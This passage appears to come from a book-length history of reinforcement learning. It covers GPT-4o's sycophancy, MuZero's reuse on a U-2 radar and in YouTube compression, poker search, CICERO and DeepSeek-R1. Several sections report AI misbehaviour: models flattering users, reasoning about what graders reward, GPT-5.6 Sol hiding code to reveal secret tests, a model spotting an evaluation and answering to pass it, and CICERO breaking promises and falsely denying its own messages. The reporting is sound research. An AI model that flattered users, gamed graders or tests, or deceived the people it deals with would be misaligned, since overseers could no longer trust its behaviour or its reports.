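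This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which had reasons to present the failure as an honest mistake, though parts of the account are unflattering. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from the other changes. The evidence about the review is firmer, since OpenAI was describing its own decisions. That evidence counts against the review assumption, because OpenAI did hold a review, but no test measured the behavior that went wrong, and OpenAI overrode the people who had sensed a problem.

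### From pleasing users to pleasing graders

A model can flatter users without knowing anything about its own training. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, where a model takes unintended actions that score well, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what would score well and acts on that. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, though it has no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader might catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o was reasoning about its reward.

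Developers train newer models heavily against automatic graders, and some models have begun to reason about these graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model comparable to DeepSeek's R1. It is hard to tell whether a model serves the developer's intentions or the grader, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

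They therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second copy was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that required breaking an explicit promise to complete. If a model's behavior depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences, the two copies should behave differently.

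| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without the swap, a model might assume that everyone shares the grader's preferences. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority each time on short programming tasks.

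The trend also appeared in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

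These checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and didn't find it. We can't tell from one failed replication on a different model whether the o3 result was unusual or whether the effect needs more RL than Olmo received.

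Cheating has also turned up close to release. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests advanced models. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model under that test setup.

More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay built on a toy mathematical model, proposed this, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing power. If 1,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 episodes of practice. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, each such trick gets one episode. In both cases, working out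 what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 episodes. A reader of the essay fairly objected that arithmetic also works across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Variety should favor any general skill, including the honest ones that developers want, and the outcome depends on which skills the model already has and how much reward they earn.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common, while a trait that no action displayed could not spread. To predict what a reward signal will encourage, developers therefore have to consider whatever tends to accompany high scores, as well as what the signal is supposed to measure.

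### Could OpenAI have acted on the warning?

By April 2025 OpenAI had evidence of reward gaming beyond a few odd games of Pong. Its own researchers had watched raters reward a shortcut, and outside researchers had shown that raters reward agreement. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. It was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but none of this work had become part of the release process. OpenAI used its evaluations of related problems, such as hallucination and deception, mostly to track progress, and they didn't directly block a launch. This suggests that researchers had identified the problem but nobody was required to use their findings.

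The opposing case is that ChatGPT differed from every prototype in important ways. The 2019 labelers were paid, followed written instructions and had their work checked. People who press a thumbs button have no instructions and are often rating a conversation about their own lives. OpenAI said users relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. No prototype had ChatGPT's memory feature or half a billion users, and the fault seems to have needed several changes at once. The early papers also look more predictive in hindsight than they were, since the 2019 labelers favored copied sentences rather than praise.

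These differences explain why nobody could have predicted this particular failure, or its seriousness, from the prototypes. They are a weaker excuse for missing it, because the prototypes' warning, though too general for prediction, could still have been used to detect the problem. A test for flattery doesn't need 500 million users, only some prompts, such as a bad business plan or a false belief stated with confidence, and a comparison between the old model's answers and the new one's. Sharma and colleagues had published tests of this sort about 18 months earlier, and OpenAI was adding its own to the release process within a week of the launch.

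Reward-seeking would be harder to catch this way, because a model that recognizes a test for flattery can pass it by giving the answer it expects the grader to reward. When GPT-5.5 had to choose between a grader's preferences and a user's, Højmark and colleagues saw it treat the choice as a test and submit the code that the user would prefer. Their method avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but it requires fine-tuning the model. Following the trend over training also requires intermediate checkpoints. For a model with closed weights, outsiders can do this only with the developer's cooperation, which Apollo Research had for o3.

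## MuZero: from board games to a spy plane and YouTube

OpenAI developed RLHF and also ran the product that used it, so its own staff could have acted on warning signs in the prototypes. A laboratory has much less control once another organization picks up a technique it has published. In November 2019 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, released a preprint about MuZero, an algorithm that learns to play games without knowing their rules. In a single test flight on December 15, 2020, the US Air Force used a modified MuZero to control a spy plane's radar. The journal *Nature* published the finished paper eight days later. In February 2022 DeepMind announced that YouTube was using MuZero to compress videos, this time in a full deployment.

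### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go has too many possible continuations for a program to check them all. DeepMind's programs combine tree search, which explores sequences of moves and their predicted results, with neural networks that suggest promising moves and evaluate positions. Each program in the series started with less human knowledge than the one before.

AlphaGo learned from past human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after training itself with only the basic rules, according to the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero took 9 hours to master chess and 13 days to master Go, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*.

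AlphaZero still relied on a perfect simulator, built from the game's rules, to look ahead. The simulator worked out the position after each imagined move, which moves were legal there, and whether the game had ended. Programmers can write such a simulator for chess, but usually not for a factory or a battlefield, where nobody knows exactly what an action will lead to. DeepMind's preprint *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses of the simulator with a model it learns for itself.

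MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in its current position, but not in the later positions it simulates. It also needs an environment to practice in, because it learns the effects of its actions by trying them. The Air Force and YouTube each had to provide one.

### How MuZero plans

MuZero has three connected networks:

- The representation network, h, turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
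- The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network, f, takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g three times, using f to evaluate each imagined state. Training doesn't require the hidden states to resemble a real board. David Silver, who led the team, told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that the program makes up an "internal fiction", and that this is fine as long as it leads to something that matches reality. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs to know that it will keep them dry but not where each raindrop will fall. The drawback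 is that an engineer can see which moves MuZero considered but can't read the hidden states as pictures of the positions it expected.

The search builds a tree of imagined futures, one simulation at a time. At each point in the tree, it follows the action with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

Here Q is the average value found so far after that action, on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the policy's probability for it, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the policy gives each of two moves a probability of 50%. The search has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.60, and move B 20 times, with an average of 0.55. A scores 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68 and B scores 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, so the next simulation tries B. The second term raises the score of moves that the search has rarely tried, and shrinks as it tries them more.

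When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried, MuZero adds the resulting state to the tree and evaluates it with its networks. It uses the new estimate to update the averages for every action on the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. During training, it usually plays the moves that the search visited most.

MuZero stores the games it plays and learns from them. The training procedure picks a stored position, runs the model forward five steps using the actions MuZero took, and adjusts all three networks together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the rewards received, the predicted values closer to how the game turned out, and the policy closer to the search's choices. The search usually chooses better actions than the policy alone, so this training improves the policy, which makes the next search more effective. Developers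 of reasoning models and coding agents later borrowed parts of this loop.

*Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) reports that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. MuZero also beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games, but it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do a lot before earning any points.

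Extra planning time helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. Increasing the time per move from 0.1 to 50 seconds raised its Go rating by more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a top professional. In Atari the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move, presumably because the learned model was less accurate there. The same limit would probably apply in messier settings, since planning further ahead helps little if the predictions are wrong.

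### What DeepMind had made public

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so weights trained on Go would have been useless for operating a radar. The Air Force needed the technique and a way to train a network on the new task.

DeepMind had published nearly everything needed to rebuild the technique. The preprint contained the equations, network sizes and main training settings, and came with pseudocode, an outline of the program in a form close to real code. Neither the preprint nor the *Nature* paper included the full program or any trained weights.

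Other programmers soon filled that gap. *MuZero General*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of public software, dates one reimplementation to December 27, 2019, weeks after the preprint. Its developers worked from the paper and the pseudocode, and chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including armed forces, use and change the code. They meant it mainly for education and had tested it on small tasks such as tic-tac-toe and landing a simulated spacecraft. They warned that it didn't always reach a human level.

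It isn't clear which code the Air Force started from. Kahn reported in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I* (2020) that the Air Force used information DeepMind had made freely available. Fourteen months later, Kahn described it as an open-source version of the software, which could mean a reimplementation by someone outside DeepMind. In June 2021, the blogger tkukurin mentioned an implementation from Google Research, but that doesn't show whether it was public before the flight. The Air Force could also have written its own program from the pseudocode.

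Computing power was an obstacle only for the largest experiments. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate games and 16 more for training. But its smaller Atari experiments needed only the equivalent of two weeks on one graphics processor, which a university group or an air force could afford.

### The U-2 flight

The U-2 is a high-altitude reconnaissance plane whose single pilot has a heavy workload. Researchers at the Air Force's U-2 Federal Laboratory adapted MuZero into a system named ARTUµ, after R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. They turned the radar operator's job into a game. *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reports that the system earned points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the U-2 was shot down in the simulation.

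Whoever sets those points decides how much danger the pilot should accept. If, hypothetically, finding a missile launcher earned 10 points and losing the plane lost 50, the system should keep searching for a launcher it is sure to find unless searching raises the chance of being shot down by more than 20 percentage points. Doubling the penalty would halve that limit to 10 percentage points.

ARTUµ trained on more than half a million simulated runs before the flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*. On December 15 it flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with a pilot whom the Air Force identified only by his call sign, Vudu. The exercise was a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike, against another computer algorithm. After takeoff, the crew handed the radar to ARTUµ, which searched for enemy launchers while Vudu watched for hostile aircraft. Both jobs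 needed the same radar, so someone had to decide which took priority.

ARTUµ made that decision, and the pilot could not override it. In an account of the flight quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020), Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, compared the software around ARTUµ to a breaker box that gave it complete control of the radar and switched off its access to other subsystems. Operators could change the switches for a different mission. The Air Force's statement also credits ARTUµ with "tactical navigation", which is hard to reconcile with Roper's account unless ARTUµ only advised on the route. Vudu flew the plane, and Futurism reported that the AI never controlled a weapon.

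Explaining the missing override, Roper wrote that putting ARTUµ in command was less about this mission than about how completely the military must embrace AI, while Air Force spokesman Josh Benedetti told the *Washington Post* that the design was meant to "provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Vudu was more modest about the system, telling the *Post* that its role was very narrow but that it performed well. Popular Science's *An AI just copiloted a U-2 spyplane for the very first time* quotes him as saying he was still "very much the pilot in command".

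The Air Force announced that the pilot and AI had achieved the mission's objectives, but did not report how many launchers ARTUµ found or how often it left the plane exposed. The flight is therefore good evidence that the Air Force could put a modified MuZero on an aircraft, but gives little indication of how well it would work in combat. Roper wrote that the Air Force wasn't ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an adversary could too easily trick current AI into a bad decision.

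### DeepMind's pledge

DeepMind and its cofounders had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, had also signed an open letter calling for a United Nations ban on them. After the flight, a spokeswoman told Kahn that DeepMind had played no part in creating ARTUµ, had licensed no technology to the Air Force, and had learned of the project from the press.

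DeepMind didn't break the pledge, because it covered what the signatories themselves would develop and ARTUµ was not a weapon. But the reconnaissance in the exercise helped to select targets for a missile strike, and Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor and spokesman for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, considered it a short step from there to letting software direct lethal action. He also argued that human oversight becomes meaningless if armed forces want decisions at "machine speed".

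The breaker box partly answers this. It confined ARTUµ to one sensor, and someone would have had to deliberately change the system to give it control of anything more dangerous. But the laboratory designed the technology to transfer easily to other systems, so its narrow role in this test is weak evidence about later ones. The Air Force has since gone much further, using AI to fly an experimental F-16. Fortune (2024) reported about two dozen such flights since the plane's first AI dogfight in September 2023, though it didn't connect them to MuZero.

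### Turning video compression into a game

By the time of the U-2 flight, DeepMind was experimenting with MuZero on video. Silver told Kahn that early tests suggested it could use 5% less bandwidth than the best previous methods.

A codec is a program that compresses video for storage and transmission and reconstructs it for viewing. YouTube often uses one called VP9. For each frame, VP9 has to choose a quantization parameter, a whole number from 0 to 255 that controls how much detail it discards. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more bits. A five-second clip at 30 frames a second has 150 frames, so there are 256¹⁵⁰ possible combinations, a number with 362 digits.

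The choices also affect one another because the whole video has a size limit. If a clip opens with a person talking and ends with a football match, using too many bits on the talking leaves too few for the match. VP9 also builds some frames from others, so a blurred reference frame can degrade the frames that depend on it. The encoder first collects statistics on the whole video, and MuZero uses them to account for difficult scenes later on.

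*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) measured picture quality mainly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR is calculated in decibels (dB) from the average squared error between the original and compressed pixels, and higher is better. An increase from 40.0 to 40.5 dB means about 11% less squared error.

The researchers tried a method that rewarded quality and penalized exceeding the size limit, but no single penalty suited every video and limit. The resulting agent tended to stay well under the limit, coming within 5% of it less than 1% of the time, and it needed more than three times as many bits as VP9's normal method for the same quality.

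They had more success when MuZero competed against itself. For every combination of video and size limit, the software keeps a running average of the quality and overshoot in past attempts, with more weight on recent ones. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats that record and −1 if it doesn't. Staying within the limit comes first, and quality matters only if both the record and the new attempt satisfy it. The limits are bitrates, in kilobits per second (kbps):

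| Past average | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40.0 dB, no overshoot | 40.5 dB, within the limit | +1 |
| 40.0 dB, no overshoot | 39.8 dB, within the limit | −1 |
| 40.0 dB, no overshoot | 41.0 dB, 5 kbps over | −1 |
| 40.0 dB, 20 kbps over | 39.0 dB, 10 kbps over | +1 |

The last attempt has worse picture quality but earns a reward because it moves toward the limit. As MuZero improves, its record becomes harder to beat, so it can keep learning from both easy and difficult videos.

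Training used 20,000 short videos and about 3,000 processor cores to run the encoder. MuZero searched 200 simulated futures before each choice. In the final tests, the researchers turned the search off because video compression has to be quick. They used the setting rated most likely by the policy network, which had learned from the search during training.

### Why the saving fell from 6.28% to 4%

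Mandhane and colleagues tested two versions against VP9's normal method on 3,062 clips. The second version had a small adjustment to its reward that encouraged it to save bits when it couldn't improve the picture. The table gives the average reduction in bitrate at equal quality, which depends heavily on how one measures quality:

| Quality measure | First version | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|
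| PSNR | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| SSIM | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| VMAF | 0.53% | 1.88% |

SSIM and VMAF are meant to come closer to what viewers notice. The headline saving of 6.28% is the best result on the measure that the training rewarded, and the saving on VMAF was less than a third as large. VP9's normal method exceeded the limit in 64% of cases, compared with 20% for the first version and 16% for the adjusted version.

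On live traffic the average saving was about 4%, according to DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022). The test clips were all five seconds long, at 480p and a narrow range of bitrates, while YouTube handles videos of every length and kind. DeepMind didn't say which version YouTube used or how it measured quality in production. If it was the first version, which saved 4.72% in tests, most of the gap between the test and live results disappears. A 4% saving is still considerable at YouTube's scale. For a ten-minute video at 500 kbps, it comes to about 1.5 megabytes per view.

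YouTube's engineers also had to correct how MuZero handled slideshows. In Kahn (2022), *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, the DeepMind researcher Chenjie Gu explained that MuZero used bits on the transitions, where the picture was changing, and left too few for the slides that people wanted to see. The cause resembles reward gaming in language models, because the score measured errors in pixels while viewers cared about the slides. Here a bad choice only blurred the picture, and the engineers fixed the problem by adding a few hand-written rules for such videos.

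### What a review before publication could have changed

The review assumption was the least accurate in the Air Force case. DeepMind had a team that reviewed research proposals for possible downstream effects, but it couldn't review a project it didn't know about. The Air Force took its own precautions, with simulated training and the breaker box, but these only addressed whether the flight was safe. The Air Force, which wanted to use the AI, was left to judge whether this was an acceptable use. The containment assumption seems to have held, since the strike was simulated and the pilot was a participant. The timing assumption also held, as nobody reported harm or a near miss. However, the Air Force removed the override because this was a test, which shows that a prototype can carry risks its developers would not accept in a finished system.

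None of the three assumptions clearly failed at YouTube. DeepMind and YouTube tested the system on stored clips and introduced it on part of the live traffic, though Kahn doesn't report whether they found the slideshow problem before viewers did. DeepMind also had a commercial relationship with the user, since Google pays DeepMind royalties for its technology. DeepMind knew what YouTube was doing and could help fix problems.

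To prevent the military use through stricter review of the paper, DeepMind would have had to act before the preprint appeared in November 2019. Peer review at *Nature* came too late, since the journal received the manuscript in April 2020, five months after the preprint and more than three months after the first known reimplementation. Before the preprint, a reviewer would have been judging a program that played chess and Ms. Pac-Man. A thoughtful reviewer could have foreseen some military interest, because the preprint presented MuZero as a step toward planning in real-world problems with unknown dynamics. But the same generality made the method suitable for compressing video, and the reviewer couldn't have released it for one purpose and withheld it for the other.

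Withholding the pseudocode alone would probably have delayed the Air Force by only weeks or months, since the equations and settings were in the paper. A licence forbidding military use would have covered DeepMind's files but not a program someone else wrote from the description. DeepMind applied for a patent on MuZero in Greece in January 2020, but a Greek patent has no force in California.

Keeping the whole method secret would have been more effective, but it would also have denied the method to every other researcher. Even then, the Air Force had alternatives. It already had a simulator in which to train ARTUµ, so it didn't strictly need an algorithm that could plan without one. Four months before the U-2 flight, a system from the company Heron Systems had beaten a human pilot in a simulated dogfight at an event run by the Pentagon's research agency. A stricter review could have kept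 DeepMind's work out of the U-2, but it probably couldn't have kept AI out of it.

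## Game-playing research in reasoning models and coding agents

The Air Force and YouTube both reused MuZero, an algorithm that programmers could rebuild from its published equations. Game research has also influenced language models more loosely, through the principle that computing for longer before acting can replace a great deal of training. A company can apply this principle without the original code or algorithm, so it is hard to trace how the principle reached products and easy to exaggerate how much a modern system owes to a game-playing one.

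### What search was worth in poker

Noam Brown started building poker programs as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so research teams simplified it by sorting similar hands into buckets and computing one strategy for each bucket. Brown told the podcast No Priors that the number of buckets played much the same role as the number of weights in a neural network. Teams in the annual competition tried to outdo one another by using more buckets, going from about 5,000 to 30,000 and then 90,000.

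In 2015 Brown's group's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals. Creating it took more than a million hours of processor time (Brown and Sandholm, 2015, *Claudico*). It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (Brown, 2026, *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides), a big blind being a bet that one player must make at the start of each hand. Brown noticed that Claudico acted instantly, while the professionals stopped to think about hard decisions. He then calculated how much the program would gain by searching for a better strategy during the hand. By his account, it would gain as much as from making the model 100,000 times larger, whereas he had scaled his models up about 100 times in three years of doctoral work. In later talks he put the search time at about 20 seconds per hand.

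The published experiments on search measured exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to an opponent who knows it and makes the best possible replies. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, used cut-down versions of poker in which they could calculate those replies. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better:

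| Game | 200 buckets | Most buckets tested | 200 buckets plus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, search reduced exploitability almost as much as using 150 times more buckets. In turn hold'em, 100 times more buckets only halved exploitability, while search cut it by five-sixths. If every further hundredfold increase halved it again, matching search would take well over 100,000 times more buckets, which is in line with Brown's figure. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the bucket counts in the table, and the trend couldn't continue indefinitely because the buckets would eventually outnumber the situations in the game. The factor of 100,000 is therefore a rough estimate for simplified poker, and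 it could be very different for other tasks.

The researchers also couldn't directly copy the search used in chess or Go. A chess program can find the best move from the current position alone, but in poker the meaning of a bet depends on which other hands the opponent would have bet. The simplest search assumes that the opponent has followed the expected strategy so far. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, this search raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. Brown and Sandholm got better results by letting the imagined opponent leave the part of the game being searched and collect an estimate of what they could have won there. This discouraged the program from fixing one weakness by creating another.

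Their next program, Libratus, used this kind of search and beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives its training time as 3 million processor hours, roughly three times Claudico's, so the match alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search.

### CICERO and the question of deception

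Brown then joined Meta and helped build CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes how CICERO connects a small language model to a planning module. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do. It chooses a move for CICERO and a desired move for the player CICERO is messaging, and the language model writes a message to fit both. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically poor.

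Self-play alone could have taught CICERO conventions that human allies wouldn't understand. The researchers therefore penalized the planner for moving too far from human play, much as the RLHF teams penalized drift from normal writing.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The other players didn't know that a program was taking part. Brown told No Priors that this was the only way to get meaningful results, because people behave very differently when they know they are playing with a program. This is mild evidence against the containment assumption, because members of the public negotiated with a prototype without knowing it, though they risked only losing a game.

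People disagree about whether CICERO also deceived them during play. Bakhtin and colleagues based its messages on the move it planned to make, a choice they said maximized its honesty. Yet the podcast's own introduction says CICERO can "lie, scheme, build trust", and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites it as a system that learned to hide information strategically.

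Part of the disagreement is about definitions. CICERO made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could sincerely promise not to attack and then attack. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts every broken commitment as deception, even an unplanned one, because it leaves the listener with a false belief. A narrower definition, which requires an intention to mislead when the promise is made, excludes changes of plan. Some of CICERO's behavior may still count as deception under that definition, since its designers used the filters partly to keep it from revealing its attacks to the intended victims. CICERO also made false statements that served no plan. Brown said on Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that CICERO sometimes denied having written something that was still visible in the chat and accused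 the other player of lying.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between CICERO and people, and found it less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. It still won nearly every game. They also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO to compare levels of communication. The most useful level added about 0.2 supply centers (the territories that count as points), a difference that was not statistically significant. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. CICERO's strength therefore seems to have come mainly from planning. This fits Brown's experience in poker better than the popular image of CICERO as a master manipulator.

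Meta suggested digital assistants as a possible use for systems like CICERO, according to The Decoder. Brown has said that many AI safety researchers liked CICERO's design, because the planner's chosen actions made the language model easier to interpret and steer. The reasoning models he worked on next had no such separate planner.

### From Meta to OpenAI's o1

In February 2023, while still at Meta, Brown said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that search in poker and Go had always been fairly specific to the game. He said a truly general way to use extra computation when answering could "unlock a lot of potential". He told No Priors that a company might spend $50 million training a language model and then only about a cent on each answer. He later moved to OpenAI, which released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

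Brown's work on poker gave him a strong reason to pursue reasoning, and he was an important contributor to o1, but OpenAI might well have built it without him. He told Latent Space that he had expected a general method to take a long time, and that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, had suggested it might not be that hard. Many of their colleagues were interested in RL and reasoning because they expected to run out of training data before computing power.

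Brown recalled a researcher who left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery but before the announcement, and who hadn't thought the discovery was a big deal. The competitor redirected its research once its staff saw o1, so in this case a product announcement spread the idea more effectively than a former employee did.

### How a reasoning model learns from checkable answers

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, describes similar training in much more detail. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by RL alone. It started from a language model that had learned to predict text, and each training step went as follows:

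1. The software picks 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the model writes 16 answers to each. A template asks it to write out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program checks each answer and gives one reward for being correct and another for following the format.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the others for the same question. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
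4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drift keep the training stable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its score rises to +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

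Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero began to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, even though nobody gave it examples of good reasoning and its reward didn't depend on how it reached an answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit them. But R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages and was hard to read, and programs can't check whether an essay is good. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, more supervised training, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

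R1-Zero resembles AlphaZero in learning from the results of its own attempts, but differs in most other respects:

| | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The rules of the game | A language model trained on human text |
| Practice | Games against itself | Questions with checkable answers |
| Reward | The result of the game | Correctness and format of the answer |
| Search | Explicit tree search | No tree search; it can reconsider steps as it writes |
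| Opponent | A copy of itself | None |

The lack of an opponent limits the comparison with game-playing. In self-play, the opponent improves as the model does. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Brown told Latent Space that this guarantee disappears outside such games, and that mathematics has no equivalent of an unbeatable strategy.

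As in poker, thinking time can replace some training, but only if a model has had enough training to think usefully. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4% by answering each question 64 times and submitting its most common answer. R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. DeepSeek's early experiments with two smaller models failed because their longer answers became repetitive without becoming more accurate.

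### How much of this comes from AlphaGo?

Demis Hassabis makes the strongest claim of a link between game-playing research and current language models. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory, Hassabis (2026) writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main language model, use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't say which ones, so he could mean tree search or just reinforcement learning on successful attempts.

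Hassabis is more specific about AlphaProof, which he calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines language models with AlphaZero's RL and search methods to prove mathematical statements written in a formal language. Formal proof suits these methods because, as in a board game, exact rules determine which steps are allowed and whether the proof is finished. AlphaProof and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode later reached gold-medal standard in 2025. He describes its approach only as "inspired by AlphaGo", a weaker connection than the one he draws for AlphaProof.

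DeepSeek's experience is evidence against a close technical link between game-playing research and reasoning models. Inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, its researchers divided answers into steps and searched among continuations, using a value model to estimate which were promising. They planned to train both the language model and the value model on the answers they found and repeat the process, but ran into two problems. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, and when they limited the search, the language model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning.

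*DeepSeek-R1* warns that this failure doesn't rule out tree search for language models, though people sometimes cite it as proof that the method doesn't work. The paper says that search can improve answers when a good value model is already available, but that using search to improve the model repeatedly "remains a significant challenge". *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into RL with checkable rewards. It extends an answer by 256 tokens at a time, to a maximum depth of about 64 extensions. Longer extensions made the search less likely to find correct solutions, and 256 tokens gave the best balance of coverage, stability and compute.

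In AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's coding agent, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. Hassabis compares this search to AlphaGo's search for the best move, and reports that AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks.

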